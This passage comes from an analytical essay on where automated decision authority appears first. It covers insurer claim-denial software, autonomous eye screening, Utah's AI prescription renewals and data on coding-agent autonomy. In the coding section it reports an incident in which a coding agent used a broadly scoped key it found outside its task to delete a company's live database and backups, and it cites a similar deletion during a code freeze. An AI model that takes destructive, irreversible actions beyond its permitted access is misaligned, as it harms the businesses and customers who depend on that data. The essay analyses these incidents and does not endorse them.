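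The timing is evidence against the idea that the weakest people lose human review first. Statistical prediction had been used on prisoners for 96 years before Louisiana made a score binding, and almost 11 years before Louisiana did so, Michigan had begun using software to accuse benefit claimants of fraud without human review. One reason may be that officials have little to lose by keeping human discretion when the people affected can't challenge it. A board that can turn down almost anyone has little use for a formula that does the same. South Carolina's parole board still makes its own decisions, and it approved 4% of applicants in 2024.

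## Patients: automated coverage denials and automated diagnosis

When an American with diabetes visits her doctor, a program can examine photographs of her eyes and clear her without a specialist looking at them. A program at her insurer can mark a blood test as one the company should refuse to pay for. She has about the same power to object in both cases, but the eye program needed a clinical trial and a federal regulator's permission to get its authority, whereas the insurer's program needed only the approval of the company's own lawyers.

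### Cigna's batches of denials

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, has used a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, for more than a decade. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described it in 2023 from internal documents and interviews with former staff. Cigna lists the diagnoses for which it will pay for each test or procedure, and software compares every claim with the list. If the diagnosis is listed for that test or procedure, the claim can be approved automatically. If it isn't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, to sign the denial.

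In two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took ten seconds. The doctors had formal authority, but the software had nearly all the effective authority, because nobody can decide a medical question in a second. Cigna hasn't published what share of the flagged claims its doctors chose to pay.

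PxDx made it worthwhile for Cigna to deny claims for cheap tests. An ordinary denial could cost the company a few hundred dollars to process, because a nurse screened the claim before a doctor reviewed it, so Cigna had paid for many of these tests without review. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. A company presentation predicted 17,800 more denials a year and savings of $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. A review costing a few hundred dollars would have wiped out that saving, so the cost of human review had protected patients from such denials.

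Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician insured through his employer, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor rejected the appeal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. An independent reviewer ruled in his favor seven months after the test.

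His case fits poorly with the idea that software is used first on groups with little power. Cigna covers or administers plans for 18 million people, many of them in good jobs, and PxDx selected cheap procedures rather than poor patients. But even a well-paid doctor has little practical power over a $350 bill if contesting it takes months. Patients were in a weak position because each decision was small, as was also true of customers wrongly refused a refund.

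Cigna disputes much of this account. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which sets out both sides of a California class action, it calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says its doctors check the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before they sign, and that the system speeds up approvals. It also told ProPublica that the reviews happen after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care. This defence has some merit, since a long review adds little when a claim plainly fails a sound written rule. It is weaker when the rule is wrong, or when the codes don't show why the patient had the test.

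In March 2025 the court dismissed the patients' main claim, which was for the benefits themselves. It let them continue with claims that Cigna breached its duty to act in its members' interests and that it broke California's unfair competition law, partly because state law requires a physician to decide what is medically necessary. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed a deadline of 29 October for the patients' request to represent a wider class, and March 2027 for the last briefs on it. No court has yet decided whether the doctors' signatures amounted to a review.

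### nH Predict and the length of a nursing stay

The second disputed system concerns much more expensive care. Medicare is the federal insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over, and about half of its members have chosen a private version called Medicare Advantage. After a fall or a stroke, a member may need weeks in a skilled nursing facility. UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, manages these stays through its subsidiary naviHealth. NaviHealth's nH Predict software estimates how long a patient will need to stay.

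The software bases its estimate on similar patients. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) describes a patient who entered a facility in June 2019 and whose care the software projected would last 16.6 days. According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth stopped coverage on day 17. This one match is weak evidence that the projection determined the cutoff, because an accurate forecast would also fall close to the day the patient was ready to leave.

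How staff had to use the estimate matters more. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts a report by the health news outlet STAT that managers set a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days. For a projected stay of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. The goal may have applied to an average over many patients, which would allow more variation in individual cases. Still, an employee judged on matching a forecast can't treat it as mere advice.

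UnitedHealth says the nH Predict software doesn't make coverage decisions. A spokesperson quoted in the Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* called it a guide to the care a patient may need and said coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. Patients and their families allege in a class action filed in November 2023 that the software replaced the physicians who should have made those decisions.

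Federal law blocked several of the plaintiffs' claims, but the judge let them argue breach of contract because UnitedHealth's plan documents had promised decisions by "clinical services staff" and "physicians". The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the tool works, how the company rewarded staff and what its internal AI review board concluded, but not the source code or underlying data. UnitedHealth told the court that thousands of employees had taken part in decisions to end coverage, so the dispute is about how much those employees decided.

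The patients also want back part of their premiums, arguing that they paid for a human review they didn't get. In August 2026 they were opposing UnitedHealth's late attempt to add a defence based on premiums filed with regulators. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), issued in May, sets a deadline of 31 December 2026 for their request to represent a class and a trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027. The trial-ready date is four years after they sued, and some of the original patients have already died.

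The Senate subcommittee found that UnitedHealth denied 1.4% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in 2019 and 12.6% in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed them. Its denial rate for all types of care barely changed. UnitedHealth says nH Predict played no part in these admission decisions. A company presentation from January 2022 suggests that staff used the tool to choose where patients should go after hospital, but UnitedHealth says this was an error in the document. The company was also testing other software at the time, including a model that led human reviewers to work faster and deny more requests. According to the company's minutes, the extra denials were due to evidence that earlier reviews had missed. The rise in denials therefore doesn't show what effect nH Predict had.

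### Appeals, and the denials that nobody re-examines

Three recent reports show how many patients appeal and how many of them win. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health research organisation KFF, covers requests for approval before treatment. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers bills for treatment already given. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, from the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), covers nursing admissions in June 2024.

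| Type of denial | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded, at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all advance requests, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, skilled nursing admissions, June 2024 | 18% | 95% |
| Traditional Medicare, advance requests, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% |
| Plans sold on HealthCare.gov, in-network bills, 2024 | Under 1% | About 34% |

The 95% figure covers only the denied admissions that patients appealed. At the inspector general's rates, patients appeal 180 of every 1,000 denials and win 171, while nobody re-examines the other 820. The insurers' error rate could therefore be anywhere from 17%, if all 820 were correct, to 99%, if all 820 were mistakes. The appeals can't narrow this range, because patients choose whether to appeal, and the denials they appeal may differ from the rest.

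Those decisions could bias the result in either direction. People with strong cases have more reason to appeal, and if they mostly do, the unappealed denials are sounder than the appealed ones. But an appeal takes energy and usually help from a relative or a hospital, so the sickest and most isolated patients may have excellent cases and never file. A successful appeal also doesn't always mean the first decision was bad, because, as KFF points out, the original request may have lacked documents that the patient's doctor supplied later.

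Appeal success rates also vary too much between kinds of care to generalize from one to another. Healthcare Dive gives 36% for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation, against the 95% for skilled nursing. According to ProPublica, a 2023 congressional letter to Cigna cited the high success rate in Medicare Advantage and suggested that, if Cigna's other plans were similar, PxDx was making people pay for care their insurance should cover. That comparison was risky, because about a third of appeals succeeded in the HealthCare.gov data. Most denials in that data had nothing to do with medical judgement, and only 5% of the reasons insurers gave were about medical necessity.

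An insurer could learn its real error rate by having independent clinicians review a random sample of denials that nobody appealed. It could also use its data to avoid appeals. In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group explored using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The subcommittee doesn't show that the company ever used such predictions to choose whom to refuse. If an insurer did, appeals would fall, but patients who don't appeal would be no better off, and outsiders would be even less likely to notice the mistakes.

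The figures for naviHealth still reflect poorly on UnitedHealth. The contractor handled half of the nursing admission requests in the HHS OIG data and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers reviewed requests themselves. Insurers reversed 97% of its denials that were appealed. That rate makes it hard to defend the original reviews as careful, even if the denials nobody appealed were different.

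The inspector general also found that insurers and their contractors refused 40% of requests for people already living in nursing homes and 11% for everyone else. Nursing home residents are probably among the patients least able to object, so the gap fits the hypothesis. But residents already receive some care where they live, which gives insurers another reason to refuse, and the data don't show whether software had a larger role in their cases.

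A patient who wins an appeal over a nursing stay may still get another notice ending coverage. In 2026 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked three large insurers how often this happens and how soon after the appeal. Their letter, in *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, also asked whether company policy still barred AI from making the final decision to refuse care.

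### Laws that require a clinician, and Medicare's pilot

States have responded by requiring a clinician's involvement. Washington's law bars insurers from refusing advance approval based on AI alone and requires a licensed practitioner to decide, and Texas, Arizona and Maryland have similar laws, according to Artificer Health's *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox*. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act took effect in January 2025.

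Like California's law on automated dismissals, these rules can be satisfied by a person who signs after only a brief look. Many states already required a doctor to review medical denials in 2022, and every PxDx denial had a doctor's signature. Many patients also fall outside these laws. State insurance rules generally don't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most insured people under 65. Federal law overrides much state regulation of Medicare Advantage, so a state law like these would have done little for the patients in the nH Predict case.

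The federal government is meanwhile extending AI review to people who had mostly avoided it. Traditional Medicare, the public version of the programme, rarely requires approval before treatment. In January 2026 it began a trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington. The trial will run until the end of 2031, according to the *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. It covers a few services that the agency considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes for chronic wounds and implanted nerve stimulators.

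In Medicare's six-state test of prior authorization, private companies use AI to review requests, but a licensed clinician must sign off on any refusal, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. In Texas, about 62% of requests were approved at the first attempt, rising to 84% after further review, so roughly one request in five was delayed before being approved. Senator Maria Cantwell's office reported longer waits at 16 hospitals in Washington state in *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*.

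The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, which gives them a reason to refuse requests. CMS also scores the quality of their work, but records obtained by the digital rights group EFF show that a low score cuts their payments by only 5–10%. The same records show that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved, and CMS made it submit a plan to correct its work. High refusal rates alone don't prove that the AI is at fault, since traditional Medicare refused 22.9% of the advance requests it received in 2024, before WISeR began. A fairer test would compare refusal rates for the same services under AI-assisted and ordinary review.

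WISeR fits poorly with the arrival version of the hypothesis. Older Americans vote in large numbers and members of Congress listen to them, yet the government chose their insurance for the trial. Their influence may still shorten the trial. Think Global Health reports that Suzan DelBene, a member of Congress from Washington State, has co-sponsored a bill to repeal WISeR, which began only six months after the government announced it.

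### An eye examination without an eye doctor

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first medical device to give a screening result without a clinician also interpreting the image. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, a condition in which diabetes damages the blood vessels of the retina and can cause blindness. Treatment works well if doctors find the condition early, but many people with diabetes don't have the regular eye examinations they should.

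A member of staff at an ordinary doctor's office photographs both eyes with a special camera. The software checks that the pictures are good enough, then refers the patient to an eye specialist if it detects more than mild retinopathy, or advises another test in 12 months if it doesn't. A specialist can correct a false alarm, but a patient with a false all-clear has no reason to complain and may lose some of her sight before the next test. Appeals would never reveal these errors, so someone had to look for them before clinics used the system.

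*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin, Birch and colleagues, 2018) describes how the company did this. At ten primary care sites, the researchers enrolled 900 people who had diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. Staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after a short training course, as they would in normal use. Every participant also had a more thorough set of images taken, which an independent reading centre at the University of Wisconsin graded without seeing the software's answers. The researchers finalised the software and set its targets before the trial started.

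The main analysis covered 819 people, 198 of whom had the disease. The system detected 87.2% of the people with the disease (its sensitivity), above a target of 85%, and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it (its specificity), above a target of 82.5%. The sensitivity figure is less certain because it is based on only 198 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 82% to 91%.

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. At these rates, the system detects 87 of the 100 and misses 13. It clears 816 of the 900 healthy people and refers the other 84 to a specialist unnecessarily. About half of the people it refers have the disease, as do about 1.6% of those it clears. The trial measured detection, so it doesn't show how many people kept their vision. But it did measure errors among all participants, including those who didn't suspect they had the disease.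 No insurer has published comparable figures for its denials.

### Which areas used medical AI first

Clinics don't always adopt authorised systems. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu, Wu, Theodorou and colleagues, 2023) searched 11 billion claims from January 2018 to June 2023 for billing codes specific to medical AI. Use was still rare. Only two applications, assessing coronary artery disease and detecting diabetic retinopathy, had passed 10,000 claims each.

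Use was more common in postcodes with higher incomes, in cities and in places with an academic medical centre, the reverse of what Eubanks and Doctorow would predict. This is partly because patients and hospitals want these products, and well-funded hospitals can afford to try them early. Doctorow's sequence, by contrast, is about technology that people would refuse if they could.

The study is a limited test of decision authority. Much of the use that Wu and colleagues counted was advisory, because the heart software gives measurements to a cardiologist, who makes the decision. Billing records also omit AI that hospitals don't charge for separately, and the income level of a postcode may not match the patient's. Still, eye screening did give software real authority, and nothing in the claims data suggests that clinics tried it in poor areas first.

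### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah let an AI system from the start-up Doctronic renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions without a doctor approving each renewal. Doctronic has an agreement with the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend certain rules for a company while it tests a product.

In a trial in Utah, Doctronic's AI system renews prescriptions online. It checks the patient's prescription history and asks the sort of questions a clinician would ask before a renewal. If it finds no problems, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy, for a fee of $4 at launch. If it is unsure, it passes the case to a doctor. The trial covers about 190 common drugs and excludes painkillers, ADHD drugs and injections. The system can only continue a treatment that a human clinician started. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of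 drug before the system handles that class alone, and Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers the AI.

Reviewing 250 cases would expose a common fault but could easily miss a rare one. If the system made a dangerous mistake once in 500 renewals, the first 250 would have a 61% chance of containing none. Doctronic also told the state that its system's treatment plans had matched those of doctors in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. That is encouraging, but urgent care is a different task from renewing prescriptions, where the dangers include a new drug that reacts badly with the old one, or a patient who has stopped having the necessary blood tests. The evidence behind the trial is therefore weaker than the evidence for IDx-DR, although the narrow choice of drugs and continued access to doctors reduce the harm a mistake can do.

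The five systems give human attention to different patients:

| System | What can happen without a clinician studying the case | Who gets a clinician's attention |
|---|---|---|
| PxDx | Payment, and in practice most denials | Patients who appeal |
| nH Predict | Disputed | All patients, according to UnitedHealth |
| WISeR | Approval | Patients facing refusal |
| IDx-DR | An all-clear | Patients with a positive result |
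| Doctronic in Utah | Renewal | Patients about whom the system is unsure |

### Why only one kind of authority needed evidence

The most direct explanation is legal. Software that detects disease is a medical device under American law, so its maker must satisfy the FDA before selling it. A rule for paying claims is part of an insurer's business, and in 2016 Congress stated that software for administrative tasks in health care, such as processing claims and determining eligibility for benefits, isn't a medical device. Cigna could therefore add the nerve test to its list after an internal presentation. States decide who may prescribe, so Doctronic needed Utah to relax its rules.

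Insurers also face much less liability for a wrong denial than clinics and AI makers face for a missed diagnosis. A clinic that misses an eye disease can face a malpractice claim, and the maker of IDx-DR has said it accepts responsibility for the system's performance when clinics use it as directed. The federal law that governs most employers' health plans generally lets a member recover the benefit the insurer wrongly refused, but not damages for the harm that followed, so an insurer that loses such a case pays little more than the original bill.

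Doctors also have more influence over diagnosis than over claims. A clinic can't use an eye-screening system unless its doctors agree to it, and they want evidence because they remain responsible for the patient. The American Medical Association, the country's largest doctors' organisation, warned of serious risks when Utah's trial began. At Cigna, the doctors who could have objected were employees, and the company sent them monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had cleared. Some told reporters that the system had frustrated them, but only after they had left the company. Patients' own doctors could appeal denials, but usually only one at a time.

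The comparison was meant to show whether patients' power makes a difference, but each of these explanations could hold even if patients had equal power in both cases. However, patients who objected together did help create the legal barrier that the makers of IDx-DR had to meet. Congress began requiring proof of safety for risky medical devices in 1976, after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, had injured thousands of women and caused a public outcry. People whose insurers refuse their claims have not yet won a comparable rule, and they are harder to organise because most of them lose a few hundred dollars and never learn that software was involved.

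## Software developers: agents acting on their users' own systems

Coding agents are programs built on language models that read files, edit code, run commands and check the results, often for many steps in a row. A developer who uses one has usually chosen it, can read what it does and can stop it with a keystroke, whereas many patients never learn that software refused their claim. Coding agents were the first general-purpose AI agents that people used on a large scale, and they went to well-paid users who can switch to a rival product. Autonomous AI therefore does not always start with people who have little power to object.

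### How long agents run alone

The most detailed public data on how much freedom developers give agents comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Its researchers followed whole sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, through which other businesses build Anthropic's Claude models into their own products. A tool call is a single action, such as editing a file or sending a message. The API covers thousands of customers, but the researchers couldn't link the calls into sessions. For privacy reasons, they also couldn't read the underlying data, so they had Claude classify it.

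In Claude Code, a turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the median turn hardly changed from about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

The increase was steady, with no jump when Anthropic released a new model, so better models probably weren't the only cause. Anthropic suggests that users were also learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from holiday may have swapped hobby projects for narrower tasks at work.

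Anthropic concluded that users give agents less freedom than the models could handle. It cited an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. METR's figure measures how long a human would need, so it can't be compared directly with a 45-minute turn. But the steady rise supports Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy is partly a design decision, separate from capability.

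### Approving less and interrupting more

Claude Code asks for permission before each action unless the user turns on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on automatic approval for everything in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used the agent about ten times. Anthropic attributes this to a switch from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something went wrong.

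That is plausible, but interruptions per turn are an imperfect measure of supervision, because a turn can contain many actions or few. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a follow-up published in June, found that a prompt set off about five actions when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and 12 when the user seemed to be an expert. If new and experienced users differed in the same way, new users would interrupt once every 100 actions and experienced users once every 133. This is only a rough check, because expertise in a subject differs from experience with the tool, but it shows that users could be watching each action less closely even while the rate per turn nearly doubled.

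The agent can also stop itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches, and 11% of its stops were to get approval before acting. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

### How much agents do outside software

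Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in the API sample, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. This probably overstates software's share of the tasks agents do, because each coding task takes many calls. If a programming task needs 50 calls and a refund decision needs two, one programming task counts as much as 25 refund decisions. Authority over customers could therefore be more common than it appears in the sample.

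Claude also rated each call from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk, based on how much harm the action could do, regardless of who would suffer it. It rated the vast majority of calls as low-risk. Deploying bug fixes to live web applications was among the riskier groups of actions, averaging 3.6 for risk and 4.8 for autonomy. Routine checks on whether a system was running properly scored 8.0 for autonomy but only 1.1 for risk. Few groups scored high on both. Many of the riskiest actions looked like security tests.

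Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, but the share of tasks that include one could be larger. If every action had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task with 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one. In practice, these actions are probably concentrated in certain products. Anthropic's example is emailing a customer, which an agent that handles complaints does routinely and an agent that fixes code may never do.

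About 73% of calls appeared to have some human involvement. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, where approving every step is less practical. The true shares could be lower, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, or higher, because customers may review an agent's work at a later stage that Anthropic can't see.

The study covers one company's products in late 2025 and early 2026, and users of other agents may behave differently. Anthropic also sells the agents it studied, so it benefits from reassuring results. The study is most useful for trends within Claude Code, where Anthropic could measure turns and approvals directly.

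### Later figures from 2026

The June follow-up examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

The work also moved closer to live systems. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%. A mistake in deployment is more likely to affect other people than a mistake in a draft. Anthropic left out sessions that ran without a person taking part, although it says they are a substantial share of use and they would be the best evidence of agents working alone.

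Software companies still involve people in most of the code their agents produce. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that human developers review that code. *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), Google's safety report on a new model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and said that humans remained involved in the parts that AI was automating. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute. Both percentages can be true because a person can direct a change without writing any of its code. The 88% figure also implies that AI made about one change in eight without such help, though someone may still have reviewed the result.

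Agents at the same lab have more freedom over experiments. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*, reports that they control part of the lab's computing budget and choose which experiments to run for the next Gemini model. Google DeepMind hasn't disclosed how much of the budget they control. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents at OpenAI independently complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks related to running trained models. OpenAI says humans are still central to the work.

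Outsiders can only partly check such statements. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access and let it publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. The public evidence about agents inside the companies that make them is therefore less complete than the best evidence about agents in ordinary use.

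### Why developers stop approving each step

Programmers could catch and undo mistakes long before they had agents. An automated test runs a piece of code and compares the result with the expected one. If an agent breaks something that a test covers, it gets an error message within seconds or minutes and can try again without asking anyone. Version control, which stores every saved version of the code, lets the agent work on a separate copy. The developer can compare the two versions line by line and either add the changes to the main copy or discard them.

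Anthropic says that in law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's output may take considerable effort, and sometimes as much expertise as producing it. It expects that people in those fields may be slower to trust agents. Familiarity probably also helped agents spread in software, since software engineers were the first to build them on a large scale and could try them on their own work.

The earlier cost model can describe this case if the developer is both the deployer and the person affected. All losses then count as D, the deployer's own loss per error. Suppose a developer's time is worth $60 an hour and approving an action takes 20 seconds, or about 33 cents. If 2% of unapproved actions are wrong and each takes five minutes to undo, mistakes cost an average of 10 cents per action. Automatic approval is cheaper, even though the developer could easily object to every mistake.

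Approval becomes worthwhile when an action can't be undone. If one action in 10,000 would destroy a database worth $50,000, the average loss is $5 per action, far more than the 33 cents an approval costs. A careful developer would therefore let an agent edit code freely but make it ask before it touches live data. On these assumptions, developers delegate so much because the work is easy to undo and check, and the developers' power to object makes little difference.

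### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent used by PocketOS, a small American company that makes software for rental businesses, deleted the company's live database and backups, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It had been doing a routine task in staging, a test environment that is supposed to be separate from the system customers use.

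The agent deleted the database in nine seconds with a single command to Railway, the company's cloud provider. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the agent had access to a digital key with broad permissions that worked outside the test environment. Railway didn't ask for confirmation, and it stored the backups on the same volume as the live data, so deleting the volume deleted both.

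PocketOS noticed quickly. Its founder, Jer Crane, questioned the agent before publishing *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* the next day under the name lifeof_jer. The agent listed the safety rules it had broken and said it had guessed instead of checking. This is weak evidence of what caused the mistake, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is accurate. Crane put more blame on the surrounding systems than on the agent.

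The deletion took longer to repair than to detect. The disruption lasted more than 30 hours and effectively halted business for some of PocketOS's clients, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*. Crane spent hours helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, then stepped in and helped restore the data within an hour. Railway also changed the command so that it no longer deletes data immediately.

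Crane had a good deal of power to object because he knew at once that something was wrong, could identify the companies involved and could tell the public. His post may have helped him get a chief executive's attention, though Cooper might have acted anyway. A claimant with a wrong Robodebt notice had no comparable way to reach the person who could fix it.

Crane had not decided to let an agent delete his database. By his account, the agent searched for a key and found one in a file unrelated to its task. The company had created that key to manage web domains. Telling an agent what not to do isn't a reliable substitute for removing its access. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database in July 2025 during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything.

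### Code that serves other people

Neither the renters whose bookings disappeared nor the rental businesses that paid PocketOS had chosen Cursor, and most of the renters had probably never heard of it. The person who can interrupt a coding agent is often not the person harmed by its mistakes, at least once the code is in use.

An error can also hurt people without crashing anything. Suppose a benefits agency asks an agent to write a program that checks claimants' declared earnings against tax records, and the agent averages annual earnings evenly across the year, as Robodebt did. That takes one line of code and could easily look like a technical detail, the kind of decision that Claude usually makes in Anthropic's data. The program would divide correctly, so its tests would pass unless someone had thought to include a claimant who worked for only half the year.

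Version control gives those claimants little protection. A developer could restore the earlier code in minutes, but that wouldn't return the money the agency had already collected.

In this example the agent would have no formal authority over claimants. But if a developer approved its code without understanding the rule, the agent would have effective authority over how the agency calculated thousands of debts. The program would then apply the rule without further help from the agent. A record of who approved each benefit decision might not mention the agent.

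### Long runs and authority over people

How long an agent runs is irrelevant to whether it has decision authority over anyone. Uber's software could suspend a driver instantly, while a coding agent may work for 45 minutes on a separate copy of a program and affect nobody.

| What the agent does without prior approval | Who feels the result | Authority over other people |
|---|---|---|
| Edits a separate copy of the code | The developer | None |
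| Deletes the developer's own test data | The developer | None |
| Changes a live website | The website's users | Yes |
| Refuses a customer's refund by email | The customer | Yes |
| Writes a benefit rule that a developer approves unread | Claimants | Effective, but not formal |

Most of what Anthropic measured in Claude Code probably belongs in the first two rows, although the company's data isn't enough to confirm this. Developers were early to give agents control over their own work, but not necessarily early to be subject to agents' decisions. They are therefore a clear counterexample to Doctorow's claim that new technology starts with the powerless, but a weaker one to the claim that decisions about people start with the powerless.

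The distinction also limits what other fields can learn from developers. Anthropic advises governments against requiring a person to approve every action an agent takes, because experienced users supervise agents by watching and intervening. This is sensible advice for a developer's own code, since the developer understands the work and bears much of the loss. When an agent decides whether to stop a benefit payment, the person watching works for the agency, and the claimant sees the decision only after it has taken effect.

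## What the cases and the surveys show about early autonomy

Software has gained authority both over people with little power to object, such as prisoners, and over people with more political influence, such as English A-level students, whose parents include members of parliament. The table compares these settings with the others. Insurance denials and eye screening both affect patients, but they have separate rows because software got very different amounts of authority in each. Benefit debts and exam grades also have separate rows. Each date is the year or decade by which software was already acting or setting the default. As set out earlier, software sets a default at step 2, acts subject to appeal at step 3, and acts with no practical appeal at step 4.

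| Setting | Step reached | Power to object | Deployer's own loss per error | Volume | Ease of checking | Reversibility | Legal barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call routing, 1970s | 3 | Low without a works council | Small | Very high | Easy | Easy | Weak in most countries |
| Benefit debts, 2013 | 3, or 4 for some | Low | Negative | High | Hard | Money only, after years | Strong on paper |
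| Insurance denials, by 2014 | 2 on paper, 3 in effect | Medium | Negative | High | Hard | Money only, after months | A doctor's signature |
| Warehouse dismissals, by 2017 | 2, though accounts differ | Low | Small while replacements are plentiful | High | Easy for speed, hard for fairness | Partial | Weak in most of the US |
| Driver suspensions, by 2018 | 3 | Low | Small while drivers are plentiful | High | Hard | Partial | EU data law, with late enforcement |
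| Eye screening, 2018 | 3 | Medium | Large | Low | Hard without a specialist | None for lost sight | Strong |
| Exam grades, 2020 | 3 | High as a group | Political | High, but only once | Hard | Easy for a few days | None |
| Small refunds, by 2024 | 3 | Medium | Small, or negative for a wrong refusal | High | Fairly easy | Easy | Weak |
| Parole eligibility, 2024 | 4 | Very low | Small for a wrong refusal, large for a wrong release | Low | Nearly impossible | None for lost years | Weak so far |
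| Coding, by 2025 | 3, over the user's own work | High | The whole loss, usually small | High | Easy | Easy | None |

The ratings are rough judgements, and ten rows are too few to test six predictors. Suppose five rows count as early and five as late, and someone marks five rows at random as "high" on a predictor. That predictor will classify at least eight of the ten rows correctly about 10% of the time. With six such predictors, the chance that at least one does this well by luck is 48%. Comparisons within a single setting are more informative because the affected people's power stays the same.

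### Which predictors separate early from late

Dates alone are a poor guide to which settings gave systems authority early, because call routing needed only a switching machine while coding agents needed language models. A fairer measure is how long deployers had usable software before they let it act. Michigan let its fraud system decide from the start, and developers began turning on automatic approval while coding agents were still new. Parole boards had formulas for most of a century before Louisiana made one binding, so by this measure the people with the least power kept human decision-makers longest.

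The deployer's own loss per error explains which decisions AI systems get to make much better than the affected person's power does. Refund agents can usually decide small refunds but not large ones, and in Louisiana a risk score can rule out parole but not grant it. The same person can face either outcome, so their power can't explain why the system has authority over only one.

The amount a deployer stands to lose may also explain why some software companies give AI more authority than others. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, found that several organisations building safety-critical products limit AI to completing code inside components that people have defined. Another company lets agents help write requirements, code and tests and analyse legal documents, while people mostly oversee the work. Programmers at all these companies are presumably about equally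 able to object, but a fault in a car's braking software costs its maker far more than a fault in an office program. Safety regulation may also explain part of the difference.

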